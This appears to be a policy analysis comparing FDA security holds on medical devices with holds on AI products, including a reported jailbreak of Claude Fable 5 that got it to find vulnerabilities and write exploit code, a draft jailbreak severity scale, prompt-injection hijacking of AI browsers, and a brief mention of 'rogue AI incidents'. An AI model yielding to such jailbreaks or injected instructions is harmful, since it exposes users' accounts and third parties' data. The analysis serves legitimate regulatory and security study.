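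In May 2015, the FDA warned that an attacker might be able to change the settings on two other Hospira pumps, both LifeCare models, which could give patients too much or too little of a drug. It recommended a risk assessment and protective steps such as isolating the pumps from the internet, as Menon describes, rather than switching to other products. The possible harm was much the same as with Symbiq, so the more plausible reason for the different advice is that Symbiq was being phased out, though the FDA did not say this explicitly.

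On 30 January 2025, the FDA warned about the Contec CMS8000, a bedside monitor that displays vital signs such as heartbeat and blood pressure. Epsimed sold the same monitor under another name. The monitor contained a backdoor, or hidden means of access, and could send patient data to an outside internet address. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* reports that analysts found both problems in all three software versions they examined. According to CISA, an attacker might also be able to exploit every vulnerable monitor on a shared network at once. The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* stated that the agency knew of no related security incidents, injuries or deaths.

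Both agencies recommended taking the monitors off networks immediately, as TechTarget reported. A patch released in July removed all the monitor's networking functions, according to the American Hospital Association (2025). Staff could still read the screen at the bedside but could no longer watch the patient from another room. In effect, the FDA accepted the permanent loss of networking to keep the monitor's other functions available, without having to wait for Contec to make the networking safe.

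No patient harm was known in any of these cases, so known harm does not explain why the decisions differed. Menon reviewed 18 FDA security communications from 2013 to January 2025 and found that the FDA had confirmed no injuries or deaths. The review omits Symbiq, which also had no confirmed injuries or deaths. The absence of reports is only limited evidence that no one was harmed. In 2020, the FDA warned that an attack on certain GE Healthcare monitoring systems might go unnoticed because it could look like normal network traffic.

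### When patients need the flawed device

The FDA has separate guidance, also from December 2016, on weighing benefits and risks before it acts against a device on the market. The factors include how much the device helps patients, how likely and how severe the harm is, how many devices have the fault, whether users can protect themselves in the meantime, and whether patients have an alternative. If removing a device would cause a shortage that hurts more people than the flaw would, the FDA can let hospitals keep using it while the maker works on a repair.

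Under the security guidance, the same reasoning applies to repairs: a protective measure should not create more risk to the device's safety and performance than the original flaw did. For example, staff had to update a Symbiq pump's drug library by hand once the pump was disconnected. The FDA warned that this was laborious and prone to error, so a hospital that disconnected its pumps to prevent a hypothetical overdose might have caused an overdose through a mistake in a manual update.

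In June 2019, Medtronic recalled 11 models of its MiniMed insulin pumps because of a security flaw that no update could fix. An attacker could change a pump's settings and give the wearer too much or too little insulin. People with diabetes could not go without their pumps, so they kept using the recalled models until replacements came. As Menon summarises it, the FDA advised them to keep the pump under close control in the meantime, keep its serial number private, watch for alarms, and check their glucose levels regularly.

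The FDA takes a similar approach to faults unrelated to hacking. When some Fresenius Kabi infusion pumps needed repair, it recognised that hospitals might not be able to take all of them out of use. It advised those that couldn't to monitor patients more closely and keep a spare pump ready wherever an interruption could be dangerous, according to Medical Device Network.

### What would carry over to AI products

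Software that diagnoses or treats disease can itself be a medical device, so some AI products already come under these rules. The rules don't cover AI browsers, and no agency reviews those before release. A similar system for AI browsers would help most by shifting the burden of proof to the developer. Outside researchers now have to show that an AI browser is unsafe, usually after people have installed it. Under a rule like section 524B, the developer would have to show reasonable security before release, with test results and a plan for handling new attacks. A company that ignored vulnerability reports would have trouble writing a convincing plan.

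A parts list that gave the name and exact version of the model behind the browser would also help, because customers would know when the developer had swapped the model.

The FDA also recommends that usability testing cover any risks a device maker passes on to users, to make sure that they can manage them. Under a similar rule, a developer whose AI browser relied on the user's approval, as SOPGuard and INTACT do, would have to test whether ordinary people notice a suspicious request.

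Other parts would need changing. The 510(k) route compares a new device with an older one, which works badly when a whole category shares a flaw. If regulators compared each new AI browser with Comet, one that was just as easy to hijack might pass. The FDA can take new threats into account, as the nursing-station example shows, but the missing protection there was encryption, which engineers know how to add and test. For prompt injection, a regulator would have to decide how much evidence amounts to reasonable assurance.

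Updates are another difficulty. In its guidance, the FDA considers a change to an algorithm unlikely to affect security if the software's structure and connections stay the same. That may be sensible for a heart monitor, but an AI browser would need new tests after every change of model. A full review each time would be slow. It might be more practical to run a fixed set of attack tests and fully review only the products that do worse than before, although developers could learn to pass those tests.

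The clinical measure of benefit transfers least well to AI products. A doctor deciding on the pacemaker update can compare two risks to the same patient's health, using malfunction rates from earlier updates. An AI browser saves its user ten minutes of shopping but exposes email, and there is no common unit for comparing that benefit with that harm. The harm may also fall on someone other than the user, since an inbox contains other people's messages.

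But a regulator might not need a precise measure to see that the shortage argument is much weaker here. People with diabetes need insulin every day, whereas most users of an AI browser can do the same tasks by hand. The main exception is probably people with disabilities that make ordinary websites hard to use, for whom an agent may be the only practical way to shop or bank alone. The FDA's treatment of the insulin pumps suggests letting people who depend on the product keep it, with extra precautions, while everyone else waits.

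## What happened when AI products were held back over security flaws?

AI companies don't need the kind of approval the FDA requires for a pacemaker, so most AI products that were held back were already in use. In the four main cases below, only Microsoft stopped a product before its general release.

| Product | Who decided | Trigger | What would end the hold | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
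| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, AI models | The US Commerce Department restricted access by foreigners; Anthropic then shut both models down | A reported jailbreak | No public test at the start | 12 June to 1 July 2026 for Fable 5 |
| Recall, a Windows feature that records the screen | Microsoft | Criticism from security researchers | Microsoft's own standards | June 2024 to April 2025 |
| Drift, a sales chatbot | Salesloft, its owner | Theft of customers' data | A security review | Offline from 5 September 2025 |
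| DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot app | South Korea's privacy regulator, with DeepSeek's agreement | Poor handling of personal data | Compliance with Korean privacy law | 15 February to 28 April 2025, for new downloads |

### The Fable 5 shutdown

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it. Fable 5 was for the public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block requests for help with hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so a jailbreak that got far enough past the classifiers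 would be dangerous.

Because Anthropic expected the classifiers to fail sometimes, it set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past the boundary would usually reach nothing dangerous. Before the launch, Anthropic spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards with help from the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. None of these groups found a universal jailbreak, which is one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. A person close to the company said the government had approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

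Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The order required a licence before any foreign national, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff, could use either model. In his letter, a copy of which Reuters saw, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the concern. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had given the company 90 minutes to comply.

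The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic had little notice and no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers found automated work frozen partway through and that companies rushed to move to competing models, including cheaper Chinese ones.

Some websites wrongly reported that Fable 5 came back around 18 June with identity checks and restrictions by nationality. One of them, Tech Jack Solutions, withdrew its story on 22 June in *Reports of Identity Checks and Nationality Controls on Fable 5 Are Unconfirmed* (2026). The model was still offline on 27 June, when Axios reported that it might return within days. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

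### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. It argued that a "narrow potential jailbreak" was not a good enough reason to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic wrote that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

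Anthropic's main evidence was a comparison with other models. On 30 June it reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could also reproduce the code that showed how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Anthropic's 12 June statement had not mentioned that code and described only the discovery of minor, already known flaws.

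Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concluded that the researchers had made ordinary defensive requests, and that turning the results into working scripts had taken several manual steps. She thought nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour, because a model that refused such requests would be worse at repairing software.

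On 14 June, security leaders published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. The organiser was Alex Stamos, who had called for an end date for Flash in 2015, when he was Facebook's security chief. The letter had more than 80 signatures at first and nearly 150 by the time Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). SC Media reported that the signatories argued models of this class were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They also argued that Chinese models with downloadable weights were only months behind, so the order would take a tool away from defenders without stopping attackers for long.

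The letter is better evidence of what defenders thought they were losing than of how serious the jailbreak was, because Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report. Some people in the security industry also criticized the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, who opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down hacking abilities that they had earlier described as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security start-up, said the letter contradicted itself. He also noted that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, according to SC Media.

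Even if other models could do everything in Amazon's report, the model behind Fable 5's safeguards was more capable than they were. An official could reasonably worry that people who had found a small gap would soon find a bigger one. Anthropic itself thinks someone is likely to find a universal jailbreak eventually. But the same worry applies to any powerful model that relies on similar safeguards, so it does not explain why the order covered only Anthropic's.

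The government's own analysis is harder to assess. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House before the order. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, declined to confirm or deny this. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026) but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation itself, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing centre. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

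The order came during a wider dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. It is therefore hard to know what the government would have done about the jailbreak alone. On the public evidence, the jailbreak looks too minor to justify taking Fable 5 away from everyone, though much of that evidence comes from Anthropic or from an expert it chose.

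### What ended the shutdown

When Apple blocked Java in 2013, the block would lift once a specified version was installed. The order of 12 June set no comparable condition, at least publicly. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day to work out what would satisfy them. On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to Lutnick that the order raised important questions for AI developers generally (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

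Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it has fewer safeguards. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government could approve the users of Mythos 5 by name, which it could not do for a product open to the public. On 27 June, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to agree to Fable 5's return, according to Axios.

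Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique more than 99% of the time and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, roughly as Moussouris had predicted. The 99% figure is for one known technique, so it doesn't show how well Fable 5 would resist a new one.

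CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when Lutnick issued his order. The new classifier may therefore have mattered less for improving security than for giving both sides something concrete to point to.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). He based the decision on Anthropic's commitments as well as the classifier. In a letter described by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report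 malicious activity. He also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Another company could not tell from these terms how well its own model would have to perform to avoid the same treatment.

No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had sued, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department had never before used export controls to restrict remote access to an AI model, and whether it can lawfully do so is still untested.

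OpenAI also limited a release that month, though no flaw had been publicly reported. On 26 June it announced that it had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and would first offer the model to a small group of vetted partners. According to Axios, OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not share it with the government before release. The president's June executive order describes such sharing as voluntary.

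### A scale for comparing jailbreaks

During the shutdown, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how bad the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with its Glasswing partners, which include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. As Anthropic describes the draft, an assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions:

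- **Capability gain.** How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? A jailbreak that speeds up experts scores higher than one that helps only beginners.
- **Breadth.** How many different targets or kinds of attack does the same technique work on?
- **Ease of weaponisation.** How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability.** How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps secret may get zero.

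The scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors cannot lower that level, but they may raise it if the jailbreak exposed a new and critical flaw in widely used software, could be combined with other jailbreaks, or could not be fixed soon. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

This rule would probably have settled the Fable 5 case in Anthropic's favour. If widely available models could already do everything in Amazon's report, the capability gain was zero and the other questions would not have counted. Anthropic, which objected to the order, thus helped write a scale that would give its own case a very low score. This conflict of interest is a reason for someone else to check the scale, but not enough to reject it.

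The rule is defensible because a government gains little by withholding one model if attackers can get the same help from ten others. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, the flaw in the Log4j software that the FDA warned about. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

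But when a whole category shares a flaw, the comparison has the same weakness as the FDA's 510(k) route. If ten companies' models can all be tricked into giving the same dangerous help, no single jailbreak would score above zero, even if the ten models together made hacking much easier. To assess a category, someone would have to compare it with a world in which none of its products were on sale.

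The scale would also need changes to apply to AI browsers. Someone who hijacks an AI browser through prompt injection gains access to another person's accounts rather than hacking expertise, so the question about capability gain would not measure most of the harm. The questions about breadth, effort and discoverability would apply more easily. A government still could not tell from a score when to act. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but that promise does not commit it to taking the model offline.

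### Microsoft's ten-month delay of Recall

Microsoft was able to act before its product reached the public. On 20 May 2024 it announced Recall, a feature for its new Copilot+ PCs that takes a picture of the screen every few seconds so that users can search for anything they have seen on it. The pictures stay on the computer, which protects them from a breach at Microsoft but not from malware on the same machine.

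Security researchers showed how weak Recall's protection was before it was due to ship on 18 June. In June 2024, Alexander Hagenah, who works for a Swiss financial infrastructure company, released a tool that could extract everything captured by Recall's original design, with "nothing encrypted, no rocket science needed". GeekWire (2026) quotes this description but wrongly dates it to April 2025.

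On 7 June, Microsoft promised that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. Users would have to use the Windows Hello login system to prove they were present before viewing their history, and the computer would decrypt the pictures only then. Six days later, the company removed Recall from the launch and said it would go to volunteer testers first, "in the coming weeks", according to Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). Microsoft still planned to launch the computers on 18 June, so it was holding back only one feature.

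Testers waited five months for Recall instead of the expected weeks. In October, Microsoft (2024) said that testers would start to get Recall that month and that a filter would keep out card details and identification numbers. The first testers received it on 22 November, according to Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024). Microsoft released it generally on 25 April 2025, about ten months after the original date, as announced in *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025).

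Microsoft's condition for releasing Recall was that it meet the company's "high standards for quality and security", which nobody outside the company could verify. But the redesign was substantial, and Microsoft postponed the release past its own target dates, which suggests that it took the work seriously. No ordinary user had Recall yet, so no user had lost data to it. This was probably the least disruptive of the four holds, since nobody had come to depend on the product.

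The argument over Recall continued. Eleven days before its general release, the University of Pennsylvania's information security office "strongly urged" the university's administrators to disable it, citing "substantial and unacceptable" problems, according to GeekWire. Hagenah later wrote a new tool that collects Recall's screenshots once the user has unlocked them, and reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. Windows Central reported that Microsoft classified the problem as "not a vulnerability" on 3 April.

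Microsoft argues that the attacker must already be running software as the logged-in user, and that Recall behaves as documented in that situation. Hagenah replied that "the vault door is titanium" but "the wall next to it is drywall" (quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*), meaning that strong encryption doesn't help much if an attacker can go around it. Both have a point, since malware with that much access can do a lot of damage on any computer, but Recall also gives it a searchable record of what the user has been looking at. The case shows the weakness of letting a company judge whether its own product is ready for release, because Microsoft decided both when Recall was secure enough and which later findings counted against it.

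### Drift and DeepSeek

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It connects to other systems that hold customer records, especially Salesforce's. In August 2025, attackers entered those systems through Drift's connections using stolen access tokens, which let one program into another without a password. Google's security researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations might be affected. The victims included security companies such as Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks.

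Salesloft, which owns Drift, worked with Salesforce to cancel the tokens on 20 August. Salesloft took the whole chatbot offline on 5 September to review it and strengthen its security. Mandiant, which Salesloft hired to investigate, found that the attackers had been inside Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, well before the thefts. Salesforce restored its connections to Salesloft's other products on 7 September but left Drift disconnected.

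Drift is the only one of the four cases with a large number of confirmed victims, and it had the least to do with AI. The attackers stole the chatbot's access tokens, so they did not need to trick it with hidden text. The damage spread widely because the product had standing access to other systems, as AI browsers also do. The shutdown was meant to prevent another theft. It came more than two weeks after the tokens had stopped working, too late to protect the data.

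South Korea's hold on DeepSeek was about privacy rather than a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The Chinese company's chatbot became popular there in January 2025. The national privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, found shortcomings in how the chatbot handled personal data, and DeepSeek admitted that it had not fully considered Korean law. On the regulator's recommendation, the company removed the app from Korean app stores on 15 February. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website still worked, so the regulator advised users to be careful about what they typed in.

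In April, the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text of their prompts, to companies in China and the United States without their consent. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April, 72 days after they had stopped. The regulator had identified particular legal duties that DeepSeek could meet by changing its policy and practices, so the condition for lifting the hold was much clearer than the one for Fable 5. The hold was also mild, because it limited new users without cutting off existing ones. If attackers had already been exploiting a flaw, it would have left every existing user exposed.

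### Removal and moratoriums without a fix

In October 2026, the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek. The order looks similar to South Korea's measure, but South Korea wanted DeepSeek to change how it handled data and then let it back. The American order is not tied to a repair in the same way, so it is closer to a ban on one kind of use. If the objection is to a Chinese company holding official data, no software update would resolve it. The order is therefore weak evidence about how to withhold a product until a flaw is fixed.

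In January 2026, California state senator Steve Padilla introduced a bill on toys with chatbots, after reports that some had talked to children about sex and dangerous objects. As introduced, the bill would ban the manufacture and sale of such toys for four years, to give regulators time to write safety rules. Most of the complaints were about the toys' behaviour rather than security flaws.

The moratorium would end on a set date, whether or not the flaw had been fixed. A toy maker that solved the problem in six months would still have to wait, and a dangerous toy could return after four years if the rules were not ready. A set date does let everyone know when the measure ends, and nobody has to agree on a test first. That may suit a field where regulators don't yet know what to test for, but it removes much of the incentive to fix a security flaw early.

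### Holds on one company at a time

The toy bill is the only one of these measures that covers a category of product. The Fable 5 order covered two versions of one company's model, while models that could reproduce the same findings stayed on sale. Microsoft, Salesloft and South Korea's regulator each dealt with a single product. Even California's freeway ban on driverless cars applied only to Waymo. Gartner did advise employers to block every AI browser, but it could not require them to.

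There are ordinary reasons to act against one company rather than a whole category. A company can withdraw only its own products, and a regulator that receives a report about one product has evidence only about that product. Testing competitors' products takes time, and a regulator that acts without testing them risks punishing a company that has solved the problem. In the Drift case, acting against one company was clearly right because the attackers had stolen that company's keys.

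Holding back one product may achieve much less when other products share its flaw. Fable 5's customers switched to other models within days, and Anthropic said some of those models could do everything that had alarmed the government. The closest precedent for a government hold on a whole category is still the 2016 hoverboard letter.

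## Which criteria justify holding back a whole category?

A hold on a whole category needs a better reason than a hold on one product, because it also stops makers that may have done nothing wrong. The precedents suggest six conditions, of which four seem necessary and two only strengthen the case.

| Condition | Role | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The products share the flaw because of their design | Necessary | No hoverboard on sale met the new electrical standard |
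| Attackers can exploit it in practice | Necessary | Researchers cut the power to a Jeep's wheels on a highway |
| Lesser measures fail | Necessary | Oracle's first Java patch did not fully fix the bug |
| The hold prevents more harm than it causes | Necessary | People with diabetes kept their recalled insulin pumps until replacements came |
| The harm is severe or hard to reverse | Adds weight | An attacker could change the dose from a Symbiq hospital pump |
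| Users cannot protect themselves, or other people bear the harm | Adds weight | Visitors to a hacked news site could not see the hidden Java applet |

The comparison of harm with benefit already includes severity, so severity doesn't need to be a separate requirement. A small loss can justify a hold if it happens to enough people, and a terrible loss may not justify one if it is almost impossible. Irreversible harm deserves some extra weight, though, because a mistaken hold only keeps people from using their browser for a few months, while leaked medical records can't be made private again.

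Users' ability to protect themselves matters mainly because it affects whether measures other than withholding the category might work. A warning is often enough if users can see the danger and only they would suffer from it, but it is much less effective when the victims are other people.

### A flaw in the design

Holding back a whole category requires showing that its products share the flaw, an issue that arose in a case about oil rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months, and a federal court blocked the order. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how governments and companies halt dangerous systems, quotes the court's description of a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The judge faulted the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed.

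The department then withdrew its order and issued another with the same effect. The district court treated this as contempt, but an appeals court disagreed because the injunction covered only the original order. The case therefore does not rule out category holds, but it does suggest that anyone imposing one should have evidence about the other products, not only the one that caused the alarm.

AI browsers have a common design, and attacks have succeeded against several makers' products. That evidence seems enough to call prompt injection a shared flaw, even though some models resist it better than others.

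Several products can fail at about the same time for unrelated reasons. Constantin presents the four attacks on AI agents in July 2026 as examples of one flaw. But in one of them, the security firm Manifold Security found that another browser extension could fake a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar, because Claude's extension never checked whether the click was real. That is an ordinary programming mistake, which Anthropic can correct without solving prompt injection. Though it is a good reason to act against this extension, it is a poor reason to act against every AI browser.

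### Whether someone must get hurt first

Holding back a category can be justified before any harm has occurred. Fiat Chrysler recalled the Jeeps after a demonstration, and the FDA told hospitals to stop using the Symbiq pump when it knew of no injuries. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waited longer, grounding the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 only after a second crash. According to Perez, it was the last major aviation regulator to ground the plane, two days after China, but it still acted before anyone had established the cause.

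When there are no victims, the case for withholding a category depends more on the demonstration, so the demonstration should resemble ordinary use. An attack that needs only a comment on a public page is better evidence than one that needs a malicious extension on the victim's computer. The attack should also work on the current version and succeed more than once. The SOPBench tests, which used harmless user requests, came fairly close to this standard.

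Some people object that defenders learn from deployment, so a hold would leave everyone less prepared. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to dangerous AI models after release, gives good reason to think this is partly true. Some risks appear only when a model is exposed to other systems, unexpected kinds of misuse, and attackers with a real target, so tests before release are unlikely to find them all.

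But a company can learn a lot without exposing the public. Volunteers tested Microsoft's Recall before its general release, and the public hacking competition collected attacks without attacking strangers' inboxes. A company also learns little from running agents unless it monitors them. In mid-October 2026, OpenAI disclosed four incidents from June, three of which it had not noticed until August or September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

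### When lesser measures are enough

O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of action a developer can take after release: block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. They suggest using the milder measures readily and setting a high threshold for a shutdown, since false alarms are costly and some customers will depend on the model.

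One invented scenario ends with a company taking its model off the market. Attackers have found ways past the model's safeguards faster than the company can patch them, and the model is giving out dangerous biological information. The technique is labeled prompt injection in the scenario, but it is closer to a jailbreak because the attackers are using the model themselves. The company considers keeping access for trusted customers but decides that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. The shutdown is reasonable because the company has already tried filters and patches and has a specific reason to think that limited access would fail too.

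In practice, companies often correct something narrower than the whole product. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of what people do to repair harm from AI, counts 97 cases in which AI companies removed harmful content or recalled a product. It groups the two actions together, so the number of recalls must be lower.

Car regulators also sometimes accept a remedy short of removal. In 2023, the US government announced a recall of about two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature, and the remedy was a remote update that added driver alerts and restrictions. Perez points out that every affected car stayed on the road.

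Outsiders can also take lesser measures. International Business Times UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that American banks are blocking other companies' AI agents from customer accounts, even when the customer has given the agent a password, while the banks explore controlled access. Blocking needs no cooperation from the browser's maker, but it protects only the bank account. An agent that can read someone's email may still be able to reset the passwords to many other accounts.

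Another lesser measure is to let companies sell a product and stop it if something goes wrong. Perez studied roughly 1,400 incidents from a public database of reported AI harms and kept 1,213 in which AI was central. In about 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. The missing means of stopping it were mostly legal or institutional for economic and informational harms, and mostly technical for agentic systems. This last finding is less certain, because two AI models did the initial coding and agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of cases. Still, it would be unwise to release a risky agent on the assumption that someone will stop it in time.

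A measure less drastic than a hold should count against one only if the maker has put it in place or will do so promptly. SOPGuard's checks on where text came from may be enough for AI browsers, but a company that has not installed anything like them cannot cite SOPGuard as a reason to keep its browser on sale. It would be fair to hold the browser back until the company installs such checks.

### Who bears the harm

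Users of AI browsers can do little to avoid hidden instructions, even if they stick to respectable sites. Employers can block the products, as Gartner advised, but some probably won't assess the risk. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest listed companies do not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. Some of those companies may be managing risks without mentioning them, so the figure is only weak evidence about what they do internally.

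People other than the user can also be harmed, such as those whose messages are in the user's inbox. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) argues that AI that does not work should be treated like other faulty products. It notes that a person injured by a defective product can generally sue without having bought or used it. That right helps victims after the harm, but someone whose message leaked from a friend's inbox may never discover which product was responsible.

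### An invented example

Suppose a regulator is considering a hold of one month on a product. The figures below are invented, and they serve only to show what the answer depends on. The hold is worthwhile when

h × L × (1 − d) > b

Here h is the chance that an attacker compromises a given user in a month, L is the average loss when that happens, d is the share of users who will switch to something equally risky, and b is the benefit the average user gets from the product in a month.

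Let L be $2,000, d be 25% and b be $5. Each compromise that would have happened costs $2,000, but the hold prevents only three-quarters of them, so it saves $1,500 × h per user. That exceeds $5 when h is more than about 0.33%, or one user in 300 each month. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers:

| Assumption | Break-even h |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.33% |
| Each compromise costs only $200 | 3.3% |
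| Half the users switch to something equally risky | 0.5% |
| The product is worth $50 a month, perhaps to someone with a disability who relies on it | 3.3% |
| Each compromise also costs other people $6,000 | 0.083% |

Harm to third parties quadruples the total loss to $8,000, so a hold becomes worthwhile at a quarter of the original risk. It also separates the user's interest from everyone else's. If h is 0.2%, the user expects to lose $4 a month and gains $5, so a well-informed, selfish user would keep the product, even though other people lose an average of $12 a month for each user. Better warnings would not solve this, because such a user already understands the risk and still benefits from keeping the product.

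The hardest number to find is h. The attack success rate from a test can't be used for it, because most users may never encounter a working attack. If real attacks succeeded about two-thirds of the time, as those on Atlas did in SOPBench, h would reach 0.33% only if about one user in 200 encountered an attack each month.

The lack of confirmed victims is useful evidence here. If each of Claude in Chrome's seven million downloads were an active user, an h of 0.33% would mean about 23,000 victims a month, with combined losses of $47 million. Banks would probably have noticed thefts on that scale, so the real rate of theft is presumably lower. This reasoning is much weaker for stolen data, because its loss doesn't show up in a bank balance.

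The break-even h in the example is above zero, so a product that attackers can occasionally hijack may stay on sale. The CPSC made the same kind of compromise with hoverboards. Companies sometimes argue, much as Anthropic did over Fable 5, that requiring perfect security would stop everything. They are right, but a break-even h above zero doesn't require perfect security.

### Users who switch and rivals who gain

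A hold can also push people towards other products, as the Fable 5 shutdown did, and some of those may be riskier. The formula assumes that the substitute is equally risky. If it were four times as risky and a quarter of users switched, the extra harm to them would cancel all the protection the others gained.

This is a reason to hold back a whole category rather than one product, since a category hold leaves fewer risky substitutes. If a regulator withheld only one AI browser and 90% of its users moved to a similar one, the break-even h would rise to 2.5%. The formula overstates the loss a bit here, since it counts the full $5 even for people who switch. If they kept all the benefit, d would cancel out and the break-even would be 0.25% regardless of how many switched. But in either case, a hold that 90% of users get around prevents little harm.

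Rivals may make more lasting gains. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a company that withdraws a product for safety may lose out to less careful competitors. A category hold removes that disadvantage among the companies it covers, but it is hard to apply to foreign sellers and cannot reach copies of open-source software that people already have. Anyone can download BrowserOS, for example, so d will never be zero.

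How much a rival's gain matters depends on the product. Another country's shoppers having AI browsers for three months longer is hardly a strategic loss. The security leaders who wanted Fable 5 back had a better argument, because they were losing a defensive tool.

The harm from a hold can also outlast it. According to Perez, drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico after the moratorium, permits fell sharply, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Counting only the benefit users lose during a month-long hold therefore leaves out lasting harm to makers, which matters especially if some of them are start-ups. This harm is probably smaller early in a product's life. O'Brien and colleagues observe that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers had built anything on them.

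### AI browsers and assistants that only summarise

AI browsers clearly meet two of the necessary conditions. Products from different makers share the flaw, and researchers can exploit it in fairly realistic tests. AI browsers also meet both conditions that strengthen the case for withholding, since a data leak cannot be undone and the user cannot see the attack.

The other two necessary conditions are in doubt. Lesser measures look promising, but most are not in place. The balance of harm and benefit is unknown, though no large thefts have been reported, so it may not favour a hold for the average user. Taking AI browsers away altogether is therefore hard to justify on the public evidence.

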